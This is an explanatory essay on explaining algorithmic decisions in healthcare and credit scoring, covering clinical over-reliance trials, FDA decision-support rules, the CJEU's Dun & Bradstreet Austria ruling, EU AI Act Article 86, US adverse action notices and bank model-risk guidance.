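Over-reliance means following a model when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which may have encouraged the radiologists to trust the rest.

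Counting how often clinicians repeat a model's mistakes can exaggerate how much the model misleads them, because they might have made the same mistakes without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), physicians who saw a wrong suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Physicians who didn't see the AI's suggestions matched its errors in 19 of 47 consultations (40%), and the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant.

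Asking people how much they trust a recommendation isn't enough either. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a small study of mostly nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

### Validation as an alternative

Two years before Jabbour's trial, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021) that current explanation methods were unlikely to make AI trustworthy, transparent or less biased in decisions about individual patients. They instead recommended rigorous validation, which tests how well a model performs, including on patients from places that didn't supply its training data.

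A post-hoc explanation can misdescribe the model, and even an accurate one leaves the clinician to decide whether the model had a good reason for its output. Nicolson and colleagues point out that a heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the model, but not what the model detected there. If the heatmap highlights a patch of lung, the model may have recognised pneumonia or mistaken something else for it. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) also warns against requiring explanations of black-box models, because this currently means relying on post-hoc methods.

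*Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of a talk by Ghassemi, still recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems. This makes sense, because an auditor can compare heatmaps from hundreds of patients. If nearly all of them highlight bones, the pattern should be much easier to catch than from a single X-ray.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) collects replies to the critics. One reply is that a simplified explanation can still be genuine, just as the ideal gas law helps people understand real gases even though it ignores many details about them. The comparison is only partly fair, because physicists know when the gas law fails, while clinicians usually have no similar guide for a heatmap. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) also defends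 explanations but accepts some of the criticisms.

The stronger reply is that validation can miss faults such as the asthma rule, which researchers found by reading the model. Validation also gives averages, so a clinician can't know from a 90% accuracy rate whether the model is wrong about a particular patient. Explanations were supposed to help clinicians recognize those errors, but the trials give little reason to think they do so reliably.

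### When medical software is not a medical device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much medical software. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software has to meet all four criteria:

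1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as heart traces.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It is intended to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

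To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers provide:

- the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients
- the inputs it needs, why they matter and how good the data must be
- a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies
- relevant information about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data

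These recommendations aren't binding, and developers can use other ways to enable independent review.

Much of this information concerns the model's development and testing, which an explanation of a single prediction leaves out. Suppose a program takes the result from a radiologist's mammogram report and returns the 9% posterior from the first section. "Her test was positive" would be a faithful explanation, but staff at the specialist clinic couldn't tell from it that the right figure for their patients is 53%. If they also had a description of the screening population, they could see that the 9% doesn't apply to their patients.

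The FDA also gives an example of software that fails the fourth criterion. The software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The developer doesn't adequately disclose the inputs or the variables that most influenced the recommendation, and doesn't say enough about the data for a doctor to judge whether the results apply to other patients.

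Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion too, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the advice. The FDA notes that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) explains that the agency moved this restriction from the third criterion to the fourth without settling what counts as urgent.

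The FDA published the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. The National Law Review had noticed that the first version still applied the time restriction to the third criterion in at least one place. In the reissue, the FDA deleted a leftover reference to time-critical decisions, a change it describes as a minor correction.

### Does the ability to review advice prevent over-reliance?

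The fourth criterion assumes that professionals who can review the basis for a recommendation will use their own judgement. The trials cast doubt on this, but they don't test the exemption directly. Jabbour's models analysed X-rays, so similar software would fail the first criterion and count as a device however good its explanations were. A heatmap also provides much less information than the FDA recommends. The result might have been different if clinicians had known that the model was trained to predict age.

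The FDA gives a prioritised list of options as an example of output that can support a clinician's judgement without directing it. But in Spitzer's trial, radiologists repeated GPT-4's wrong diagnoses most often when they saw a ranked list. The software in the trial read scans, and GPT-4 made too few mistakes for the percentages to be precise, so the result is a reason to test ranked lists in exempt software, not to ban them.

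The legal criterion concerns what the software is intended to enable, so a developer can meet it without showing that clinicians review the advice or catch mistakes. The FDA says that some developers may need usability testing, but a trial that included deliberately wrong recommendations would be better evidence of whether clinicians do so. Exempt software doesn't go through the FDA's device review, which leaves hospitals and clinicians to assess the validation studies themselves.

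Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers doesn't qualify for this exemption. Xu and colleagues' preprint supports that distinction because it found that explanations increased over-reliance among the public but not among physicians.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case sets out a claim about a system, the evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) describes a safety case as an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular context. Engineers often draw the case as a diagram that breaks the main claim into smaller ones, so reviewers can see which lack support.

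Engineers normally test a system against written requirements, but nobody can write a complete specification for recognising pneumonia. Jia and colleagues suggest that explanations can partly fill this gap by letting clinicians check whether a model relies on medically sensible factors. They apply the idea to a system that helps decide when to take patients off mechanical ventilation. They conclude that explanations are valuable evidence but can't establish safety on their own.

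For a chest X-ray model, an assurance case might include these claims:

| Claim | Useful evidence |
|---|---|
| The model uses relevant parts of the X-ray | Heatmaps from many patients, and tests that alter parts of the image |
| It is accurate for this hospital's patients | Validation on the hospital's own records |
| Clinicians make better diagnoses with it | A trial with clinicians, including cases where the model is wrong |
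| It remains accurate in use | Monitoring after the hospital introduces it |

Heatmaps mainly support the first claim. They could have exposed the reliance on age in Jabbour's model before any clinician used it, but sensible heatmaps wouldn't show that a model improves diagnosis.

Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Systems*, provide a reusable argument that a model is interpretable enough. Developers who use it must justify the method and format of an explanation for a particular audience, setting and time. For example, a heatmap might suit an engineer auditing a model but not a doctor making an urgent decision.

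### A validity case for each claim about a person

A system can be safe and accurate at one task while an institution uses its output to support a different claim. In October 2026, Mukundan and colleagues proposed that institutions making consequential decisions prepare a "validity case" for each kind of claim they make about people. It would cover three questions:

- Construct validity: does the output measure what the institution says it measures?
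- Internal validity: does the evidence support the relationship that the institution infers from it?
- External validity: does that evidence apply to these people and this setting?

Their positive example is software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Doctors have a clear definition of the disease, it causes visible changes, and researchers have compared the software's results with specialists' judgements. This supports the claim that the software can detect the disease. Using it to decide on referrals or treatment in a particular clinic would require more evidence.

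A university that treats test scores as a measure of academic potential has a harder case to make. Suppose marks depend on test scores X₁ and school quality X₂, with coefficients β₁ and β₂. If the university's linear model leaves out school quality, its coefficient for test scores becomes

b₁ = β₁ + β₂ × Cov(X₁, X₂) / Var(X₁)

For example, if β₁ = 0.5, β₂ = 2 and each extra test point goes with 0.1 more units of school quality, then b₁ = 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.7. An explanation that reports 0.7 is faithful to the model, and that number may be useful for predicting marks. But 0.2 of it reflects schooling, so it doesn't measure a student's capacity to learn. Rejecting students from poor schools on that basis could add to their disadvantage.

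Evidence doesn't always have to give an exact value. If it supports only a range, Mukundan and colleagues ask whether the decision would be justified throughout it. The admissions classifier illustrates part of this check, since its decisions stay the same for any prior from about 0.249 to 0.508. The university would still have to justify the other probabilities and the threshold.

A validity case would also specify independent review, monitoring and remedies. If the evidence didn't support a claim, the institution might have to collect more evidence, restrict how it used the model, withdraw the claim or reconsider earlier decisions. The US government's voluntary guidance on AI risk already distinguishes the same three kinds of validity, and the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine what their data are supposed to measure. The proposal would add a specific burden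 of proof for the claim behind each use. For traits such as diligence or potential, an institution might never be able to meet that burden. Mukundan and colleagues would then require it to make a narrower claim or make the decision another way. Interviews need validation too, so replacing the model with them wouldn't remove the burden.

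## Credit scores: a European court ruling and American bank guidance

A credit score estimates how likely a person is to pay what they owe. Companies can buy scores from specialist agencies, so the staff who turn a customer away may not know how the agency calculated them. European law gives the customer a right to an explanation. American lenders have to give reasons when they refuse credit, and American bank supervisors publish separate guidance on how banks should check their models. An explanation that helps a refused customer may be of little use to someone checking the model, and vice versa.

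### A refusal over €10 a month

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom court documents call CK. It relied on an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which found that she wasn't creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. D&B had already given her a score and stated that it applied "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data. It went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to tell her more. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that what D&B had told her wasn't enough. D&B still disclosed nothing more, and the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, declined to act because it thought D&B had met its obligation.

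CK challenged the council's decision, so a court in Vienna had to work out exactly what D&B was obliged to tell her. The court noticed that the explanation D&B had already given her was apparently false. The information, including the score, showed very good credit standing, yet in the real assessment she had been judged unable to afford €10 a month.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed at least four things:

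- the personal data that D&B had used to work out each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value she had received for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted D&B to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that the other information was accurate. In 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how much of this the law required.

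### What the court decided

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) gives them access to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and information about the significance and likely consequences of the processing.

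The CJEU had already ruled in December 2023, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision. The court's adviser Richard de la Tour (2024) explains in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that it does if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to sign or end a contract. In that situation, an agency can't defend itself by saying that it only calculates scores and leaves the decisions to its customers.

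The CJEU ruled on CK's questions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. It held that a person in her position has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The court reasoned that the purpose of this right is to let people contest a decision, which they can't do effectively if they don't understand the reasons for it.

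The explanation also has to be concise and intelligible. A company doesn't meet this requirement by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation in detail. It also can't use the complexity of its model as an excuse for giving no explanation.

The CJEU left it to the Vienna court to decide what D&B had to disclose, and didn't go through the expert's list item by item. It suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

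The court also said that CK had a right to see the profile that led to the refusal if D&B had never given it to her. D&B would then have to explain why that profile differed from the favourable result it had told her about.

The CJEU held that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give that information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person can see. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU held that a country can't settle the question in advance.

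### Which explanations would be good enough?

An invented scorecard makes it easier to compare the options. A company adds up an applicant's points for four factors and accepts anyone with at least 50:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time in current job | Under 3 years: 5. From 3 to 9 years: 15. At least 10 years: 20 |
| Time at current address | Under 2 years: 5. At least 2 years: 15 |
| Existing loans | Two or more: 0. One or none: 10 |
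| Payment record | Any missed payments: 0. None missed: 20 |

One applicant has spent two years in her job and one year at her address. She has no loans and has never missed a payment. She gets 5 + 5 + 10 + 20 = 40 points, so the company refuses her.

The company could truthfully tell her that it weights the four factors equally, since it adds up the points, but that wouldn't explain why she got 40. The formula alone wouldn't explain it either, because it's just a sum. The third and fourth items on the expert's list would make the formula useful. Once she has her own points and the intervals, she can work out that one more year in her job would get her accepted.

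A counterfactual gives her that answer: "We would have accepted you if you had been in your job for three years, or at your address for two." This is short and describes the rule the company used. It also helps her contest the decision, because if she has lived at her address for three years and the agency's record is out of date, she knows which record to challenge.

A sufficient reason, the exact kind of explanation described for the admissions classifier, should also qualify. Her sufficient reason is "less than three years in your job and less than two at your address", which limits her to 40 points whatever her other answers are. The CJEU didn't mention sufficient reasons, but this one is concise and true of the rule the company applied.

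Feature attributions are more doubtful, partly because somebody has to choose what to compare the applicant with. She scores 25 points less than the strongest possible applicant, who would score 65, and her job accounts for 15 of those points, or 60%. That figure is correct for this comparison, but she can't tell from it that 10 more points would have been enough.

Some courts had accepted much less before the CJEU's ruling. Górski (2026) reports in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that an Amsterdam appeal court and Austria's Federal Administrative Court each required only aggregate weights, which show how much a factor counts across all cases. Such weights can mislead an individual. In Górski's example, income has half the weight in a model overall, but credit history decides a particular case. The CJEU's ruling covers the result in the person's own case as well as how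 the system works, so aggregate weights alone probably no longer satisfy the law. They can still be part of an explanation, and Richard de la Tour's opinion lists the weighting of criteria among the things a company should describe.

Górski's main objection is that technical explanations are designed for developers, and giving them to borrowers creates "regulatory fiction", meaning formal compliance with no real effect. Even lawyers were unsure how to interpret texts in which LIME and similar methods had highlighted the important passages. Górski compares the lender to a judge, who is expected to give reasons based on facts and law, not a record of the neurons that fired during the case. A lender should therefore justify a refusal by setting out the facts, the relevant legal and contractual terms, and an argument that leads from them to the decision.

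A justification would be easier for most people to argue with. The company would also have to defend its use of time at an address, which neither the counterfactual nor the sufficient reason requires. But a company could write a persuasive justification that had nothing to do with how it produced the score. The CJEU's phrase "actually applied" seems to rule this out, so a lender that offers a justification would still need to include a faithful explanation.

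### Who can check that an explanation is true?

The false information in CK's case was discovered because it contradicted the refusal. A false explanation consistent with the refusal would be harder to detect. Suppose the company tells the applicant with 40 points that three years in her job would have been enough, when its real rule requires ten. Her data and score fit both versions, so she cannot tell which is true.

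Other people's results could show whether the company's statement is true. If somebody with four years in a job and otherwise identical details also got 40 points, the statement is false. According to Richard de la Tour's opinion, the expert in CK's case wanted at least 25 similar cases, without anonymisation, to make such comparisons. The invented scorecard has only 24 combinations of intervals, so 25 well-chosen cases could cover all of them. A model with dozens of inputs has far too many combinations for that, and a false explanation could easily agree with 25 cases.

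Those comparison cases are also other people's financial records. Richard de la Tour thought CK had no general right to them, though anonymised examples might help her understand the decision. He also thought an explanation should be complete enough for her to verify a consistent causal link between the method and the result. The CJEU didn't include that test in its final answer. It held that she can check whether her personal data are correct, but this doesn't verify the link, since a company can apply a false description to accurate data.

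So a data protection authority or a court, with an expert's help, is the most realistic choice to check an explanation. Under the GDPR, an authority can demand all the information it needs for its work. If that includes being able to run the model, it can test a counterfactual by changing one entry and rerunning the model. A sufficient reason takes more work to check, because it has to hold for every combination of the other inputs.

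The Vienna court pointed out that when only an authority or a court sees the information, the person who wants to contest the decision may be unable to argue about it. She also has to persuade someone to examine it, so an expert may never see an explanation that nobody challenges.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act contains another right to an explanation. A person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person thinks it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as the industry body Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes.

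Article 86 differs from the GDPR in two practical ways. The duty to explain falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, so CK would have asked the phone company rather than D&B. Article 86 can also apply when the decision isn't solely automated, such as when an employee looks at a score and then decides.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for stand-alone systems, including those used for credit assessment, to 2 December 2027. The lawmakers' reasons included delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

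Article 86 was not postponed. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the list of amendments skips from Article 77 to Article 95. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general starting date is still 2 August 2026. In *Digital Omnibus AI*, the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte advises companies to check the date for each obligation rather than assume a blanket postponement.

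Even so, borrowers may get little from Article 86 for now. Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed part of the act. A lender could argue that no credit-scoring system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 doesn't yet apply to any of them. A borrower could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the act's list of high-risk uses and so applies without Article 6.

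The act also exempts companies that supply or use a high-risk system already on the market before the new date, unless the system's design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that keeps an existing scoring system could therefore stay outside the act for years.

Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. Górski argues that Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive already does so for credit scoring. It entitles consumers to a clear and comprehensible explanation of a credit assessment, including the logic and risks of any automated processing and its effect on the decision. It applies whenever automated processing is involved, so it avoids the dispute over whether a decision was "solely" automated. But the directive covers credit agreements, so it might not have helped CK, who wanted a phone contract. Article 86 may matter most in cases like hers, if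 a person at the phone company makes the final decision.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, an American lender that turns down an application has to send an adverse action notice stating the principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) explain in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that these have to be the actual reasons for the decision, but that the lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

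For the applicant with 40 points, a notice could therefore give "time at current address" and "time in current job" as the reasons without mentioning the two-year and three-year cut-offs. She would learn which records to check but not how close she was to being accepted, while the European counterfactual would give her both.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, used to publish circulars on how this duty applied to algorithms. Circular 2022-03 covered lenders that use complex algorithms, including AI, in credit decisions, and Circular 2023-03 covered the tick-box reasons on the bureau's sample forms. According to *Pramana* (2026), a paper on checking AI agents' claims, telling applicants that "the model rejected you" wasn't enough, and a tick-box couldn't replace the actual reason.

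The CFPB has withdrawn both circulars. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* gives 12 May 2025 as the withdrawal date for the first, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025) lists the second. *Pramana*, published a year later, still describes the second circular as if it were in force.

The withdrawal removed the bureau's published view of the law but did not change the law. The bureau also issued a final rule on Regulation B in April 2026, but Shanklin and colleagues, who consulted the notice requirements that June, still describe a duty to give the principal reasons. A lender with a complicated model is therefore in the same legal position as before, but has less official guidance on what the duty requires.

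### Choosing the principal reasons

With a scorecard, it might seem obvious which factors hurt an applicant most, but even there the answer depends on the comparison. Here are the refused applicant's points again, next to two possible reference points. The averages in the last column are invented:

| Factor | Refused applicant | Strongest possible applicant | Average of applicants who just passed |
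|---|---|---|---|
| Job | 5 | 20 | 12 |
| Address | 5 | 15 | 14 |
| Loans | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Payment record | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Total | 40 | 65 | 51 |

She trails the strongest applicant by 15 points on her job and 10 on her address, but she trails applicants who barely passed by more on her address (9 points) than on her job (7). In a model with many factors, the choice of comparison could change which reasons appear on the notice.

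The official commentary on Regulation B gives the second kind of comparison as an example, using applicants at or slightly above the passing score. Shanklin and colleagues agree that the reference should be close to the threshold, because the notice has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it. They examine a US bank's proposed procedure, which ranks factors with the single-reference version of Shapley values. The procedure allows a reference close to the threshold, but the bank's illustration uses an applicant at a favourable 75th percentile on every input.

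Interactions between factors are harder to deal with. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, four problems raise an applicant's risk score by a total of 9.5, measured in log-odds. A past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add a combined 4, but only when they occur together.

Shapley values split the joint effect equally, so short history and heavy use get 2 each. A notice with two reasons would name the delinquency and the inquiries. Suppose the lender refuses anyone who scores above 6. Removing the delinquency would lower the score to 6.5, and removing the inquiries would lower it to 7, so neither change alone would reverse the decision. If the record of heavy credit use were a mistake, correcting it would lower the score to 5.5 and reverse the decision, but the notice would give the applicant no reason to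 check that record.

Ranking factors by what would happen if each one changed separately would fix this example but fail in others. Suppose a lender adds a penalty when either of two problems is present, and an applicant has both. Removing just one would leave the penalty in place, so this method would attribute none of the penalty to either problem, even though they clearly caused it. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law doesn't settle which method to use, and that a lender should have to justify its choice.

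An auditor with full access to the model would have the same difficulty, because common tests of faithfulness can disagree. One test, called sufficiency, keeps only the factors named in the explanation and checks how much of the score remains. Another, called comprehensiveness, removes the named factors and checks how far the score drops. Applied to two possible notices for the same applicant, they give these results:

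| Reasons in the notice | Score with only these problems | Score without these problems |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Delinquency and heavy credit use | 3.0 | 2.5 |

The first notice does better on sufficiency, because 5.5 is closer to the full score of 9.5, while the second does better on comprehensiveness, because removing its two problems lowers the score further. Both notices name real influences on the model. Anyone who certifies that a lender's reasons are faithful should therefore state which test they used and why it suits the purpose of the notice.

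### Guidance on checking bank models

American bank supervisors are also interested in explanations, but for a different reason. A bank that relies on a bad model can lose money or misstate its accounts. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued guidance on this "model risk". The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaces SR 11-7 from 2011. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

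SR 26-2 describes three parts of validation:

- Assessing conceptual soundness means examining the model's design, assumptions and data, and the tests its developers ran.
- Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened.
- Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change.

SR 11-7 had the same three parts, according to *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026). The paper came out a month after the replacement but still treats the older letter as current.

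SR 26-2 discusses interpretability under conceptual soundness, which is one part of validation. For some models, reviewers can examine the theory behind the design. For others, SR 26-2 suggests that "interpretability measures" or comparisons with other models may be more practical. Explanations are therefore only one option, and a bank could use comparisons instead.

Outcomes analysis can find faults that an explanation wouldn't show. Suppose a bank's model gives 1,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default. About 40 should default, and if they do so independently, chance alone will rarely produce more than 55. If 70 default, the model is probably underestimating the risk, even if the bank can explain every score perfectly. (In a recession many borrowers may default together, so the bank would also have to consider whether the economy was to blame.)

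But outcomes analysis has its own gap, similar to the one in the pneumonia data. A bank finds out whether the people it accepted repay their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have. If the model wrongly refuses everybody who has recently moved house, the repayment records may include too few recent movers for the bank to discover the mistake. A reviewer who reads the model's structure could notice the rule and question it. This is a good reason to use interpretability alongside outcomes analysis, although feature attributions can also mislead reviewers, as an earlier section explained.

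The guidance also covers models that a bank buys. Even if the supplier keeps its code, data or method secret, the agencies consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design and performance and to monitor its results. D&B's customers were in a similar position. A company that can't find out how a score works will struggle to validate it or to explain it to someone the company refuses.

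Like the FDA's recommendations on medical software, SR 26-2 isn't binding. Supervisors won't criticise a bank simply for not following it, but they may act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The guidance currently excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them new and fast-changing. Banks have to rely on their own risk management to decide what controls these systems need, even though researchers find them the hardest models to explain. "Generative AI" here means systems such as language models. A naive Bayes credit scorer is also generative in the statistical sense, but the guidance covers it as a traditional statistical model.

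### Contesting a decision or validating a model

The European and American rules treat an explanation as a means to different ends:

| Rule | Who gets the explanation | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15, after the CJEU's ruling | The person whom the company assessed | To understand an automated decision and contest it |
| Regulation B | The refused applicant | To learn where the application fell short and spot errors |
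| SR 26-2 | The people who validate the bank's model | To judge whether the model is sound and what its limits are |

Applicants and validators need different explanations. "We would have accepted you after two years at your address" may be what an applicant needs. It doesn't help a validator much, because it gives no evidence that people who stay at one address are more likely to repay. A report showing that the model predicts defaults accurately would be far more useful to the validator, but it wouldn't help an applicant whose address is wrong in the agency's records.

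Each kind of check can also catch problems that the other misses. A lender whose model is accurate across 100,000 borrowers can still refuse one of them because of a false record, which only that borrower is likely to notice. And a lender can send every applicant a faithful explanation of a model that predicts repayment no better than chance.

Regulation B also serves the applicant, so the difference isn't simply between Europe and America. Shanklin and colleagues describe the regulation's purposes as education and the correction of errors, which are close to what CK needed. The EU's high-risk requirements, postponed to December 2027, address problems such as bias and poor accuracy in the systems themselves.

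The weakest point in the applicant's position is that she can't check the reasons she receives. The people who validate the bank's models could check them by running the model, changing one input at a time and seeing whether the notices list the factors that mattered. SR 26-2 doesn't call for this test, but a bank would still have a good reason to do it, because Regulation B, which is binding, requires the bank to give applicants the actual reasons.
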